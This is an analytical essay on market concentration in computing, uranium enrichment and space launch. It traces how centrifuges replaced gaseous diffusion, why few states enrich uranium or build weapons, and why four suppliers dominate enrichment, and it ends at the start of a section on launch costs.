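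People disagree about how much credit antitrust deserves for this spread. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, describes Congress and the Justice Department as pursuing an active policy against IBM, part of an American habit of undermining successful national companies. The legal scholar Tim Wu calls that habit a form of industrial policy. Those who think the policy worked point to unbundling and the PC. IBM let Microsoft license the PC's operating system to other manufacturers, and at one time owned 13% of Intel without taking it over. A company that didn't fear the courts might have kept tighter control of both.

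There is also a good case that technology did more than the government's antitrust suit to spread computing beyond IBM. Minicomputers were already on sale before the 1969 suit. IBM also had commercial reasons to unbundle, because programming was becoming expensive and RCA, whose machines were partly compatible with IBM's, could benefit from the software IBM gave away. IBM's wish to launch the PC quickly is enough to explain why it bought parts from outside. Its worst losses came a decade after the government dropped the case. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded in 1996 that the prevailing approach of intervening in close ties between computer buyers and sellers was unjustified, since new suppliers had strong incentives to help customers leave their existing ones.

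IBM held around 70% of the mainframe market when the case began and, by number of machines, almost as much in 1994, so antitrust did little to reduce its share. The clearest effect of antitrust was to open markets around the mainframe. In software, the result was mixed for IBM's competitors, because unbundling encouraged independent companies to write programs for IBM machines, and these programs later helped keep customers on them.

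### Mainframes and cloud computing today

IBM is now the only major manufacturer of mainframes descended from System/360. Its latest model, the z17, was released in 2025 and can still run many programs written decades ago. NEC makes mainframes of its own design, mainly for Japanese customers, while Unisys runs its mainframe software on ordinary Intel processors. Fujitsu plans to stop selling mainframes around 2030. The mainframe market has become more concentrated as its share of computing has shrunk. Its main customers are still banks, insurers, airlines and governments.

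Cloud computing, in which customers rent processing and storage in a provider's data centres over the internet, has partly brought concentration back outside the mainframe market. It revives the time-sharing business model without the long-distance telephone charges that held it back. Synergy Research Group, a market-research company, estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon received about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Their combined 62% is less than IBM's share of the mainframe market once was. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, the three contribute about 1,400 points, whereas a single company with 70% contributes 4,900.

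Cloud customers also build up investments that are expensive to move. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, and identified charges for transferring data out and technical differences between services as obstacles. But unlike a mainframe user in 1965, a cloud customer can buy a capable server for a few thousand dollars and run it on its own premises. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's shares of the rental market are therefore weak evidence of how many organisations could own their computing.

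## How did enriching uranium stop needing a giant plant?

Computers spread once the smallest useful machine became cheap. The smallest useful enrichment plant also became far cheaper, mainly because engineers switched to a different method of enrichment.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, and governments treat it as potential weapons material.

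The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so engineers separate them by weight, which differs by only a little over 1%. Each step barely changes the mixture, so they connect many steps in a series called a cascade.

The industry measures and sells enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units depends on how much uranium enters and leaves a plant and on the proportion of uranium-235 in each stream. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, point out that separative work measures effort, not energy. Two plants can therefore do the same amount of separative work using very different amounts of electricity.

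By the standard formula, turning 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium into one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% uranium-235 takes about 6.2 separative work units (SWU). A plant can make the same kilogram from 8.4 kilograms by leaving less uranium-235 in the waste, but that takes 7.7 SWU. When enrichment is cheap, buyers can therefore use more of it to save on uranium. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* equates 3 million SWU a year with about a third of American demand for nuclear fuel.

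### K-25

In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved K-25, a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its planners expected construction to cost $100 million. It cost $500 million, and the plant employed 12,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*.

K-25 used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium as a gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they pass through slightly more often. Each pass separates so little that K-25 needed 2,892 stages. They filled a U-shaped building almost half a mile long and more than 1,000 feet wide, larger than the Pentagon. The equipment would have stretched about 20 miles if laid end to end, and all of it had to work with almost no leaks.

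The pumps needed an enormous amount of electricity, and the government chose Tennessee partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could supply it (Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, 2005). K-25 also had its own power station, the largest steam-electric plant built up to that time. The builders started on the station first, partly so that they could sell it to the Authority if gaseous diffusion failed.

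R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who has written much of the centrifuge's history, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025 that the K-25 plant used three times as much electricity as Detroit. He said it could enrich enough uranium for 20 nuclear weapons a year. The electricity figure seems high for 1945, when the plant was still coming into operation, but K-25 clearly used an exceptional amount of power.

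### Why the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge

In 1941 the American programme allotted nearly four times as much money to gas centrifuges as to gaseous diffusion, the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (2012). A gas centrifuge spins the gas at high speed, which presses the heavier molecules more strongly towards the wall. All the centrifuge work went to the physicist Jesse Beams’s laboratory at the University of Virginia.

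Beams's centrifuges could not run for long without breaking down. Gaseous diffusion had serious problems too. Its developers had no satisfactory barrier when construction of K-25 began, and they were still working on one in late 1944. But a committee that compared the methods in December 1942 thought diffusion was most likely to succeed, partly because it expected less mechanical trouble. The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge in 1944.

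This was a reasonable choice for a government in a hurry. The managers could overcome many of the difficulties of gaseous diffusion by buying more pumps, buildings and electricity, but more money might not have made a centrifuge run reliably by 1945.

In a 2012 article that Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argues that the technology of the time could have produced a working centrifuge. He attributes the failure to a preliminary design that Beams's group never fully developed. A few engineering changes, most using techniques from around 1900, later made the machine reliable. Wellerstein calls this conclusion bold because it contradicts the usual belief in the Manhattan Project's technical superiority. The project investigated many methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory, so one group's failure could end work on that method.

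Kemp's evidence shows that the necessary techniques existed, but not that another group would have combined them before the war ended. Soviet researchers took several years to combine them without wartime pressure.

After 1945 the United States had a working enrichment process and little reason to look for another. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme, added more diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge and built two more giant plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) notes that the Americans had led in centrifuge design but gave it up while the technology was still immature.

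### The Soviet centrifuge and Gernot Zippe

The Soviet Union continued the work with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. Progress was slow at first. A prisoner who returned to Germany told American intelligence that one of his colleagues did not expect centrifuges to ever work on an industrial scale.

The breakthrough came in the early 1950s, though historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Wellerstein emphasises two of the captured scientists, Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe. *Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, a history of the Soviet and Russian programme, credits Russian experts with proposing the decisive design in early 1952. Both describe a centrifuge that was simpler and much more reliable than Beams's. The Soviet Union went on to develop eight generations of it.

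The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and he briefed American officials in Washington in early 1957. The next year, the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had failed to make centrifuges reliable. His results between 1958 and 1960 persuaded the Commission that the method had great potential, according to a briefing by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

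An enrichment plant needs many centrifuges connected in a cascade, so getting one to work was not enough. In early 1960 the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a contractor to the Commission, reported no sign that anyone had successfully run even two together. The Commission then paid the company to try, to judge how centrifuges could affect the cost of enrichment and the spread of nuclear weapons. Within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and was running a cascade at 80% efficiency.

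The team had several advantages. Union Carbide already knew how to handle uranium gas on an industrial scale because it operated the Oak Ridge diffusion plants, and the team started from a proven design. The team also ran a trial rather than a production plant. Its success is good evidence of how small a development team could be in an advanced country that had Zippe's design, but weaker evidence about anyone else.

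The slowest programme Kemp found, in Australia, had fewer of these advantages. By his account, it never employed more than six people, none with experience in enrichment or high-speed machinery, and took about six years to develop a working technology. Those six years do not include building a full plant, but the team was tiny compared with the wartime effort at Oak Ridge.

### Electricity

Centrifuges use about one-fiftieth of the energy that gaseous diffusion needs for the same separative work, according to World Nuclear News' *Usec revises costs, capacity and schedule for enrichment plant*. Gaseous diffusion typically uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), while modern centrifuges use roughly 50.

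Our example is a hypothetical plant that performs 10 million SWU a year, a little more than American reactors need by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's measure, and buys electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per SWU | 2,500 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Electricity used in a year | 25 billion kWh | 0.5 billion kWh |
| Average power demand | 2,850 megawatts | 57 megawatts |
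| Yearly electricity bill | $1.25 billion | $25 million |
| Electricity cost per SWU | $125 | $2.50 |

The diffusion plant needs the full output of nearly three large nuclear reactors. The centrifuge plant needs about 2% of that, so electricity becomes a minor running cost instead of the main one.

The difference also affects who can start enriching uranium. In 1960 Union Carbide estimated that a small centrifuge plant, able to supply a few nuclear weapons, would need about four megawatts. A gaseous diffusion plant would need hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands. The plants would have had different outputs, so these figures don't show how much more efficient centrifuges were. But a diffusion plant needed as much electricity as a large city, while the small centrifuge plant needed only as much as many factories already used.

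Later machines needed even less space and power. According to Kemp, a modern centrifuge hall with the same capacity as K-25 would cover about 25,000 square feet, the size of a school gymnasium. K-25 enclosed 44 acres, about 77 times that area. At the typical consumption that Wood and colleagues give, 160 watts per square metre, the modern hall would use less than 400 kilowatts.

### The price of a small plant

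Centrifuges lowered running costs and also reduced the minimum efficient scale, the size a plant needs to compete on cost. Lower running costs alone would not have opened enrichment to small producers.

A centrifuge separates much more in one stage than a diffusion barrier does, so a centrifuge cascade needs far fewer stages. An operator can increase output by adding more of the same machines. World Nuclear News' *American Centrifuge construction begins* describes a commercial plant with a modular design that let its owner add capacity relatively cheaply. A diffusion plant, by contrast, needs its long chain of stages before it can deliver any useful product, and large pumps and barriers are more economical than small ones.

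*Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, an economic study, identifies these economies of scale as the reason countries without nuclear weapons did not consider enriching uranium. Centrifuges then let newcomers build much smaller plants that could compete commercially.

The smallest plant that can compete commercially is still far larger than the smallest that can make material for a weapon. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) estimated that a plant of the second kind could cost "as little as $20 million" (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). His estimate is for a plant that uses 1960s-style centrifuges and enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians would build it, and it would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

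The $20 million is the low end of what such a plant might cost, and covers only the plant. A weapons programme also needs uranium, a way to turn it into gas and back into metal, and people who can design a bomb. A government that failed several times before it succeeded would spend more. Kemp's estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

K-25 cost $500 million, or roughly $6.6 billion in 2014 money, about 330 times the cost of Kemp's small plant. But K-25 could supply 20 weapons a year, so it cost $330 million for each weapon's worth of yearly capacity, about 16 times as much as the small plant. The cost of entry thus fell 330-fold because capacity became roughly 16 times cheaper and a plant could be 20 times smaller. K-25 was also a rushed, first-of-its-kind project, so some of the sixteenfold saving may not come from the change of method.

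Commercial plants remain very expensive. The estimated cost of one that the American company USEC planned in Ohio rose to $2.3 billion. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, is planning a multibillion-dollar investment to add 2.1 million SWU a year in New Mexico, as Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports. Even a demonstration can cost more than Kemp's small plant. The US government agreed to contribute $30 million to the first year of one with only 16 advanced centrifuges, according to an announcement reproduced by the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the nuclear fuel industry. A government that wants a few bombs can accept high costs and frequent breakdowns, but a company that sells reactor fuel has to meet safety rules, keep its machines running for many years and match its rivals' prices.

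### A new method and better industry

Kemp's second reason why enrichment became easier, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that countries' own abilities have grown while the technologies needed for nuclear weapons have stayed the same. He says that better design and manufacturing tools made the basic centrifuge of the 1960s an ordinary engineering task, and that nearly all states could now build one without foreign help.

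This seems to conflict with his argument that engineers could have made the centrifuge work during the Second World War. If the techniques were already decades old, the United States had not been held back by its manufacturing. Both claims can be true if they apply to different countries. In 1944 the United States had excellent workshops but lacked a good design. After 1960 many poorer countries could have learned the outline of Zippe's design, but they had few workshops that could build it. As their industries improved, more of them could make use of a good design.

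The later history of gaseous diffusion suggests that better industry would not have ended the need for giant plants without the centrifuge. Engineers had almost seventy years after K-25 to improve diffusion plants, and the last two large ones, at Tricastin in France and Paducah in Kentucky, each had a capacity of more than 10 million SWU a year. Argentina built a diffusion plant of only 20,000 SWU a year, so a small one was technically possible for a government willing to accept the expense, but no one has made such a plant competitive. Centrifuge plants now range from under 1,000 SWU a year to about 10 million, according to the WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*.

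Centrifuges reduced the size of a useful plant, and industrial progress then let more countries build one. Neither change depended on a steady fall in component prices like the one that made computers cheap. The basic centrifuge design that spread was decades old, and countries did not need the newest and most efficient machines.

### The end of gaseous diffusion

Owners kept the large diffusion plants running for decades after centrifuges had proved practical, because they had already paid for the plants. Replacing an old plant benefits its owner only when running it costs more than building and running a new one.

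USEC's planned centrifuge plant would have cost $2.3 billion for a capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year, or about $600 per SWU of yearly capacity. If investors need 10% of that every year to recover their money with a profit, building the plant adds roughly $60 to the cost of each SWU. Centrifuges save 2,450 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which are worth $60 when electricity costs about 2.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Below that price, keeping the old diffusion plant is cheaper, assuming other running costs are equal, so long-term access to cheap power could keep an inefficient plant in business.

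The plant at Portsmouth closed in May 2001 and the one at Tricastin in June 2012. Tricastin's French owner replaced it with centrifuges under a licence from Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Paducah, the last large diffusion plant in the West, was losing money by the time it closed in May 2013. USEC went bankrupt soon afterwards without having built its commercial centrifuge plant, despite decades of American research and a design the government had helped develop. In January 2026 the WISE Uranium Project listed 52.2 million SWU of enrichment capacity worldwide, and all but 20,000 SWU of it used centrifuges.

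Developers hope lasers will replace centrifuges in turn. Laser enrichment uses light tuned to affect one isotope more than the other. Combs (2021), who runs a nuclear-fuel consultancy, wrote that it promised even lower costs. The WISE list for January 2026 contains no laser plant, but Global Laser Enrichment, owned by Silex Systems of Australia and Cameco of Canada, applied in 2025 for a licence to build a commercial one near the closed diffusion plant at Paducah. The costs of laser enrichment and the smallest size at which a plant can compete will remain uncertain until someone has run a commercial plant for several years.

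## Why do so few states and firms enrich uranium when many could?

After 1960 a government no longer needed a giant plant to enrich uranium, but most governments that could have built a small one did not. Most of those that did build one never made a nuclear weapon. Governments held back from weapons mostly for political reasons. Four suppliers, all mainly government-owned, hold nearly all the capacity to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. There are so few because a newcomer has to compete with suppliers that built their plants long ago and already have the customers.

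### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programmes

In 2014, Kemp set out the evidence that many countries could enrich uranium, both in his article and in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, which Henry Sokolski edited for the US Army War College. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies.

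In his chapter, Kemp counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines, and 14 developed these without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. Other accounts of his work give slightly different numbers, though the differences are too small to affect the argument. Nextgov mentions 21 programmes, and Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), counts 13 countries that managed without help (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*).

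Success in this survey means having a basic centrifuge ready for mass production, not building a full plant, producing weapons material or designing a bomb. Programmes without foreign assistance took 25 months on average to develop such a centrifuge, and most took between one and three years. Reaching this stage is a sensible test of latent capability, but many countries that pass it would still be years from a weapon.

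"Without foreign assistance" also overstates how independent these countries were. Nobody abroad was actively helping them, but nearly all the programmes that started after 1960 worked from reports that Gernot Zippe had written in Virginia and the US government had published, so they did not have to invent the centrifuge themselves.

This record only weakly supports Kemp's conclusion that nearly any country could build a simple centrifuge. The 20 countries all obtained centrifuges, so we cannot tell from them how many others tried and quietly gave up. Several, such as Germany, Japan and Sweden, were among the world's most industrialised countries, although China, India and Brazil were much poorer when they began. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a conference presentation, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and had to buy what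 they needed abroad. Kemp points out that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran had all started programmes before foreign help arrived. This shows that they intended to develop centrifuges, but they might still have failed without that help.

### The Nuclear Latency dataset

Political scientists have measured latent capability by looking at the plants countries built. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed the capacity to make nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, but only ten of them acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, leaving nine nuclear-armed states today.

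The dataset covers enrichment by any method and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used reactor fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach chose these facilities because obtaining bomb material is the hardest step in making a bomb. They searched public records on 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each facility. They found 241 facilities, and a later version of the dataset, *nl_1.2_df*, has 253 entries.

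A country counts as latent if it has operated even one facility, and 40% of the facilities were laboratories. Yugoslavia therefore qualifies, although its plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”* (2020) criticises this yes-or-no measure because it puts Iraq and Libya, which failed to build a bomb, in the same group as countries that had mastered the technology. The measure also leaves out countries that could build a plant but never have. The figure of 31 therefore overstates how many countries could have made a bomb quickly and probably understates how many could have done so eventually.

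The dataset does not necessarily contradict Kemp on foreign help. Of the 31 countries, 27 built at least one facility with assistance that a foreign government had approved, but that assistance could have been for a reprocessing plant, or for one enrichment plant among several. Kemp asked whether a country had developed a centrifuge by itself, which it can do even after buying other nuclear equipment abroad.

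The total of 31 also covers more than seventy years. At the peak in 1987, 22 countries operated 99 plants. The number of countries with a working plant has changed little since the early 1970s, though according to Kemp the number able to build one kept growing. Many countries that could have built a plant therefore never did, and others built a plant but not a bomb.

Forecasting the spread of weapons from the spread of technology can overestimate it. Someone who expected every country with a plant to become a nuclear power would have been wrong about 21 of the 31. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that already has a plant can change its mind and build weapons much faster than one that has to start from nothing.

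A plant may also be useful to a government that never builds a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach compared military disputes between 1945 and 2000 and estimated that a country with latent capability was nearly 40% less likely to become a target than a similar country without it. A potential attacker might fear pushing such a country into building weapons. They call the result preliminary, and the countries with plants may have been safer for reasons the comparison missed. If the effect is real, a government can get some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without the political drawbacks of having one.

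### Why most countries stopped short of weapons

Lack of interest in weapons only partly explains why so few states and firms enrich uranium. Of the 31 countries, 22 built at least one plant with a military purpose or military involvement, and the other nine had only civilian plants. The ten that acquired weapons are presumably among the 22, so about 12 countries had a military plant but never produced a bomb.

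Jenkins quotes Kemp as writing that the causes of abstinence "lie beyond the scope" of his survey. But in his interview with MIT News, Kemp suggests that most governments without a serious security threat valued their economic and political ties more than a bomb. He adds that international norms played a part, and that a few governments could not run a research programme well enough.

The absence of a threat could explain restraint in countries such as the Netherlands and Italy, but not in Taiwan or South Korea, which both faced powerful enemies and started weapons programmes. They gave up those programmes under diplomatic pressure. Kemp observes that such pressure has worked mainly on countries that depend for their security on a strong opponent of proliferation. For Taiwan and South Korea, that was the United States. An alliance reduces the need for a bomb and lets the protector threaten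 to withdraw its protection. Pakistan and Iran had less protection to lose, and pressure did not make them give up their programmes.

An alliance does not always prevent a country from building nuclear weapons, and some countries have stopped pursuing them without an alliance. Britain and France built theirs while allied with the United States. Sweden explored building them, developed centrifuges and then stopped, even though it did not join NATO until 2024.

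Trade gives governments another reason to hold back. A country with a civilian nuclear industry needs foreign fuel, equipment and services, and could lose them if it tried to build a bomb. Its industry also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. The “Danger Zone” article gives these reasons why civilian programmes have seldom led to weapons, citing Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) among other research. Some exporters of natural uranium also make buyers promise not to enrich it at home without permission. The effect of trade is hard to separate from that of alliances, though, because many countries that trade heavily with the United States are also under its protection, while North Korea had little of either trade or protection.

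The best evidence for norms comes from the period around 1968, when governments began to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. "Danger Zone" cites a count by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt of the countries rich enough to attempt a weapons programme. Of these, 24 of 58 (41%) had engaged in nuclear weapons activities before the treaty opened for signature, compared with 13 of 83 (16%) afterwards.

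A norm against nuclear weapons would produce such a fall, but so would other changes. The treaty also brought inspections, which made a secret programme riskier even for governments that didn't care about the norm. By 1968 five countries had nuclear weapons, and others had considered getting them and decided not to. The countries that became rich enough later may have had less reason to want a bomb.

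Jenkins gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty much of the credit. Writing in 2014, he counted only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had abandoned them well short of a weapon. His account seems too favourable, because North Korea joined in 1985, worked towards a bomb while it was a member, then left and tested one in 2006.

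Weak organisation explains a few cases. According to Kemp, Libya's political and bureaucratic institutions held it back, and Iraq's may have done the same. Libya worked on centrifuges for about 16 years before foreign intelligence agencies discovered the programme, and it bought designs and equipment from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but it still failed. Kemp also says that Khan's customers received incomplete information about a machine that was unusually hard to make, so Libya's poor purchases were partly to blame. Even so, a competent team might have recognised the problem and turned to a simpler design.

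Iraq is a less certain example because it received sound advice from experienced German engineers. The 1991 Gulf War and subsequent inspections ended its programme, so no one can know whether its institutions would have made it fail.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose work the “Danger Zone” article cites, puts much more weight on organisation. He argues that many weapons programmes failed because rulers interfered in technical work and undermined their scientists' professionalism. This fits Kemp's finding that a few engineers with ordinary equipment could develop a centrifuge quickly if their country did not interfere. It also resembles Horowitz's argument that an organisation needs more than money to adopt a technology. “Danger Zone” cites a count of 26 countries that attempted or explored nuclear weapons without acquiring them, but some of these decided that they did not want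 a bomb, so the count does not measure how often bad management was to blame. Bad management also cannot explain why Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have run commercial enrichment plants for decades, have not built nuclear weapons.

The explanation that fits most cases is that states build nuclear weapons when they see serious threats and do not trust an outside power to protect them. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea were all in this position, while Japan and South Korea faced threats but relied on the United States. The explanation is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because an analyst can always conclude that a country that built a bomb must have distrusted its protector. It also implies that American allies could become more willing to build one if they found American promises less believable.

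Countries that refrain from building nuclear weapons may become less likely to build them over time. The "Danger Zone" article proposes that the risk of a country building a bomb is highest at a middle level of nuclear development. Countries below that level cannot make one, and those that pass through it without making one have already turned down many opportunities. The analysis is preliminary and covers a selected group of countries. The pattern could also arise without any change of attitude, since the governments that most wanted weapons would have built them before reaching a higher level.

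### Four suppliers of reactor fuel

Most countries with nuclear power stations buy enriched uranium from abroad. Four suppliers dominate the market: Urenco, Russia's Rosatom, France's Orano and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). The WISE Uranium Project lists each plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU). Its figure for China, 1.5 million SWU a year, is almost certainly much too low, but China does not publish enough information to determine the actual capacity. The last column of the table shows how the shares would change if CNNC's capacity were 10 million SWU a year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

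| | Listed capacity (million SWU a year) | Share as listed | Share if CNNC had 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | 24.3 | 47% | 40% |
| Urenco | 17.6 | 34% | 29% |
| Orano | 7.5 | 14% | 12% |
| CNNC | 1.5 | 3% | 16% |
| All others | 1.3 | 2% | 2% |

The uncertainty about China affects how the suppliers rank, but the market is highly concentrated either way. In both columns the four suppliers have about 98% of the capacity, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is roughly 2,900 or 3,500, far above the 1,800 threshold in American merger guidelines. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, puts Russia's share of world capacity at more than 40%.

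The West has even fewer independent producers than these shares suggest. Urenco and Orano both get their centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company, which they jointly own. Urenco also owns the only large commercial plant in the United States. Nearly all Western commercial capacity therefore depends on one manufacturer's centrifuges.

The United States used to be a much larger producer. Its diffusion plants at Paducah and Portsmouth had a combined capacity of 18.7 million SWU a year, about four times that of Urenco's plant in New Mexico. During the 1950s and 1960s, other countries could in practice buy enriched uranium only from the United States, the Soviet Union or another major nuclear power. In 1973 the American government feared that demand would exceed its capacity and briefly stopped taking orders. According to Kemp's chapter, this reinforced other countries' belief that they needed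 their own plants.

After the Cold War, the United States also became a major customer of Russia. Under the Megatons to Megawatts agreement, Russia diluted uranium from its nuclear weapons and sold it as fuel for American reactors. The agreement ended in 2013, the year the Paducah enrichment plant closed. Over four decades, the United States had lost its lead as customers built their own plants and its old enrichment method became uncompetitive.

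### Why there are not more suppliers

A plant large enough to make uranium for a bomb can be far too small to supply a power station. American reactors, with a total capacity of nearly 100 gigawatts, need about 15 million separative work units (SWU) a year, according to Power Magazine, so a large one-gigawatt reactor needs roughly 150,000. The WISE list puts the capacity of Pakistan's Kahuta plant, which served its weapons programme, at 5,000 SWU a year, about one-thirtieth of that. Urenco's plant at Gronau in Germany, with a capacity of 3.5 million SWU a year, could supply about 23 such reactors.

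Few countries have enough reactors to use the full output of a plant that size. Centrifuge plants can grow in small steps, but a newcomer still has to develop or license a centrifuge, train staff, satisfy regulators and guard the site. Suppose this costs $500 million and investors need a return of $50 million a year. A country with two large reactors would use 300,000 SWU a year, so that return would add $167 to the cost of each SWU. At a plant the size of Gronau, it would add only $14. An established supplier has already paid most of these startup costs and can often expand by adding machines at a site it owns.

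A newcomer could spread its costs by exporting, but most potential customers already have contracts with other suppliers. Utilities order fuel years ahead because a reactor without fuel earns nothing. If contracts last ten years and their end dates are spread evenly, only a tenth of demand becomes available each year. A newcomer that won a fifth of that would gain two percentage points of the market a year and take five years to reach 10%. It would also have to persuade customers to rely on a plant that had never delivered anything, while its lenders might want signed orders before they paid for construction. Established suppliers don't have this difficulty, and one of them, Urenco, has reported a record order book (World Nuclear News, *Urenco reports order book at record levels*).

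State ownership helps the established suppliers survive when business is poor. Rosatom and CNNC belong entirely to their governments, and the French state owns most of Orano. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and German utilities own the rest. These governments want secure fuel and control over a sensitive technology as well as profit, so they have reasons to keep open a plant that a private owner might close. Russia inherited an industry that the Soviet state had built partly for weapons, and its first centrifuge plant opened in 1957, long before it had a large export business. America's USEC, which the government privatised in 1998, later went bankrupt, but it also had the oldest and least efficient plants, so its failure does not prove that private ownership was the cause.

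A government that wants its own plant can pay the extra cost despite these commercial obstacles, as Japan has done with a plant of about a million SWU. Most governments have not thought this worthwhile when several foreign suppliers were willing to sell. Russia and Kazakhstan also hold small reserves of reactor fuel, 120 and 90 tonnes respectively on the WISE list, to reassure countries that fear being cut off for political reasons.

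### How slowly market shares change

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Western governments a strong reason to find other suppliers. In 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium but allowed exemptions until 2028 because American utilities could not replace the supply at once.

The United States may still have trouble getting enough enriched uranium in 2028. Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that the end of Russian supplies will leave a gap of about 486 tonnes, or 25%. Five other facilities that the US government selected as possible suppliers will probably not be operating by then, so the country is likely to need to import more from its allies.

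The new Western capacity is small compared with Russia's. Urenco plans to add 2.5 million SWU a year in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany, according to The Northern Miner's *Breaking the West's uranium enrichment bottleneck*. That is about a tenth of Rosatom's listed capacity. Urenco is adding 700,000 SWU of this in New Mexico and has installed half of it. If Russia has been meeting a quarter of American demand, or 3.75 million SWU a year, the whole New Mexico expansion will replace less than a fifth of that supply. Some of the new European capacity could also serve American utilities, but European utilities want to replace Russian fuel too.

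More than three years after the invasion of Ukraine, Rosatom still claimed to be well ahead. In September 2025, senior Rosatom official Kirill Komarov said that a quarter of American nuclear power stations relied on Russian uranium (China Daily, 2025). He put Rosatom's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 40% (Arab Times, *Russia remains world leader in uranium enrichment*). Rosatom has an interest in appearing indispensable, but his market-share figure is close to the independent estimate of its capacity.

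Even a complete American ban will leave Russia's centrifuges in place. Rosatom will lose sales unless it finds other buyers, so its share of output may fall while its share of capacity stays the same. It could offer the idle capacity to other countries at a low price, which would make it harder for new Western plants to find customers outside the United States.

China can reduce Russia's share of enrichment capacity without taking Russia's customers. CNNC bought its first commercial centrifuge plants from Russia in the 1990s and later built more with its own machines, mainly to supply China's growing number of reactors. In the table, raising CNNC's capacity from 1.5 million to 10 million SWU lowers Rosatom's share by seven percentage points, with Rosatom's capacity unchanged. China could expand like this because, unlike most countries, it had both a large home market and a government willing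 to pay.

Much higher demand would leave room for more suppliers. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, estimates that the United States could need 31 million to 97 million SWU a year, as Power Magazine reports. Those figures assume that the country has 250 to 490 gigawatts of nuclear power, two and a half to five times its current capacity, and many advanced reactors that need more highly enriched fuel.

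Fear of shortages could bring in new producers sooner. RSIS reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants in case their fuel supply is disrupted, much as others did after the United States stopped taking orders in 1973. Such plants might never compete with Rosatom or Urenco on price, but they would enable more governments to make weapons material if they chose to.

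## Why did reaching orbit get cheaper while launch became more concentrated?

In 2025 SpaceX, an American company founded in 2002, put roughly four-fifths of the world's payload into orbit by mass. (Payload is whatever a rocket carries, such as satellites, cargo or people.) No uranium enrichment supplier has so large a share of its market. Yet launching a kilogram costs about 96% less than it did in 1960. Average costs fell largely because payloads moved from expensive rockets to cheaper ones. By the 2020s SpaceX was flying the cheapest large rocket, so this shift also concentrated launch in one company.

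### Launch costs since 1960

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026), a study in PNAS Nexus, estimated the cost of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. In 2024 dollars, the average cost of launching a kilogram fell from $87,023 in 1960 to about $20,000 by the early 1970s. The decline then stalled for two decades after the United States retired the Saturn V, the Apollo programme's giant Moon rocket. The average began falling again in the early 1990s and reached $3,868 in 2025.

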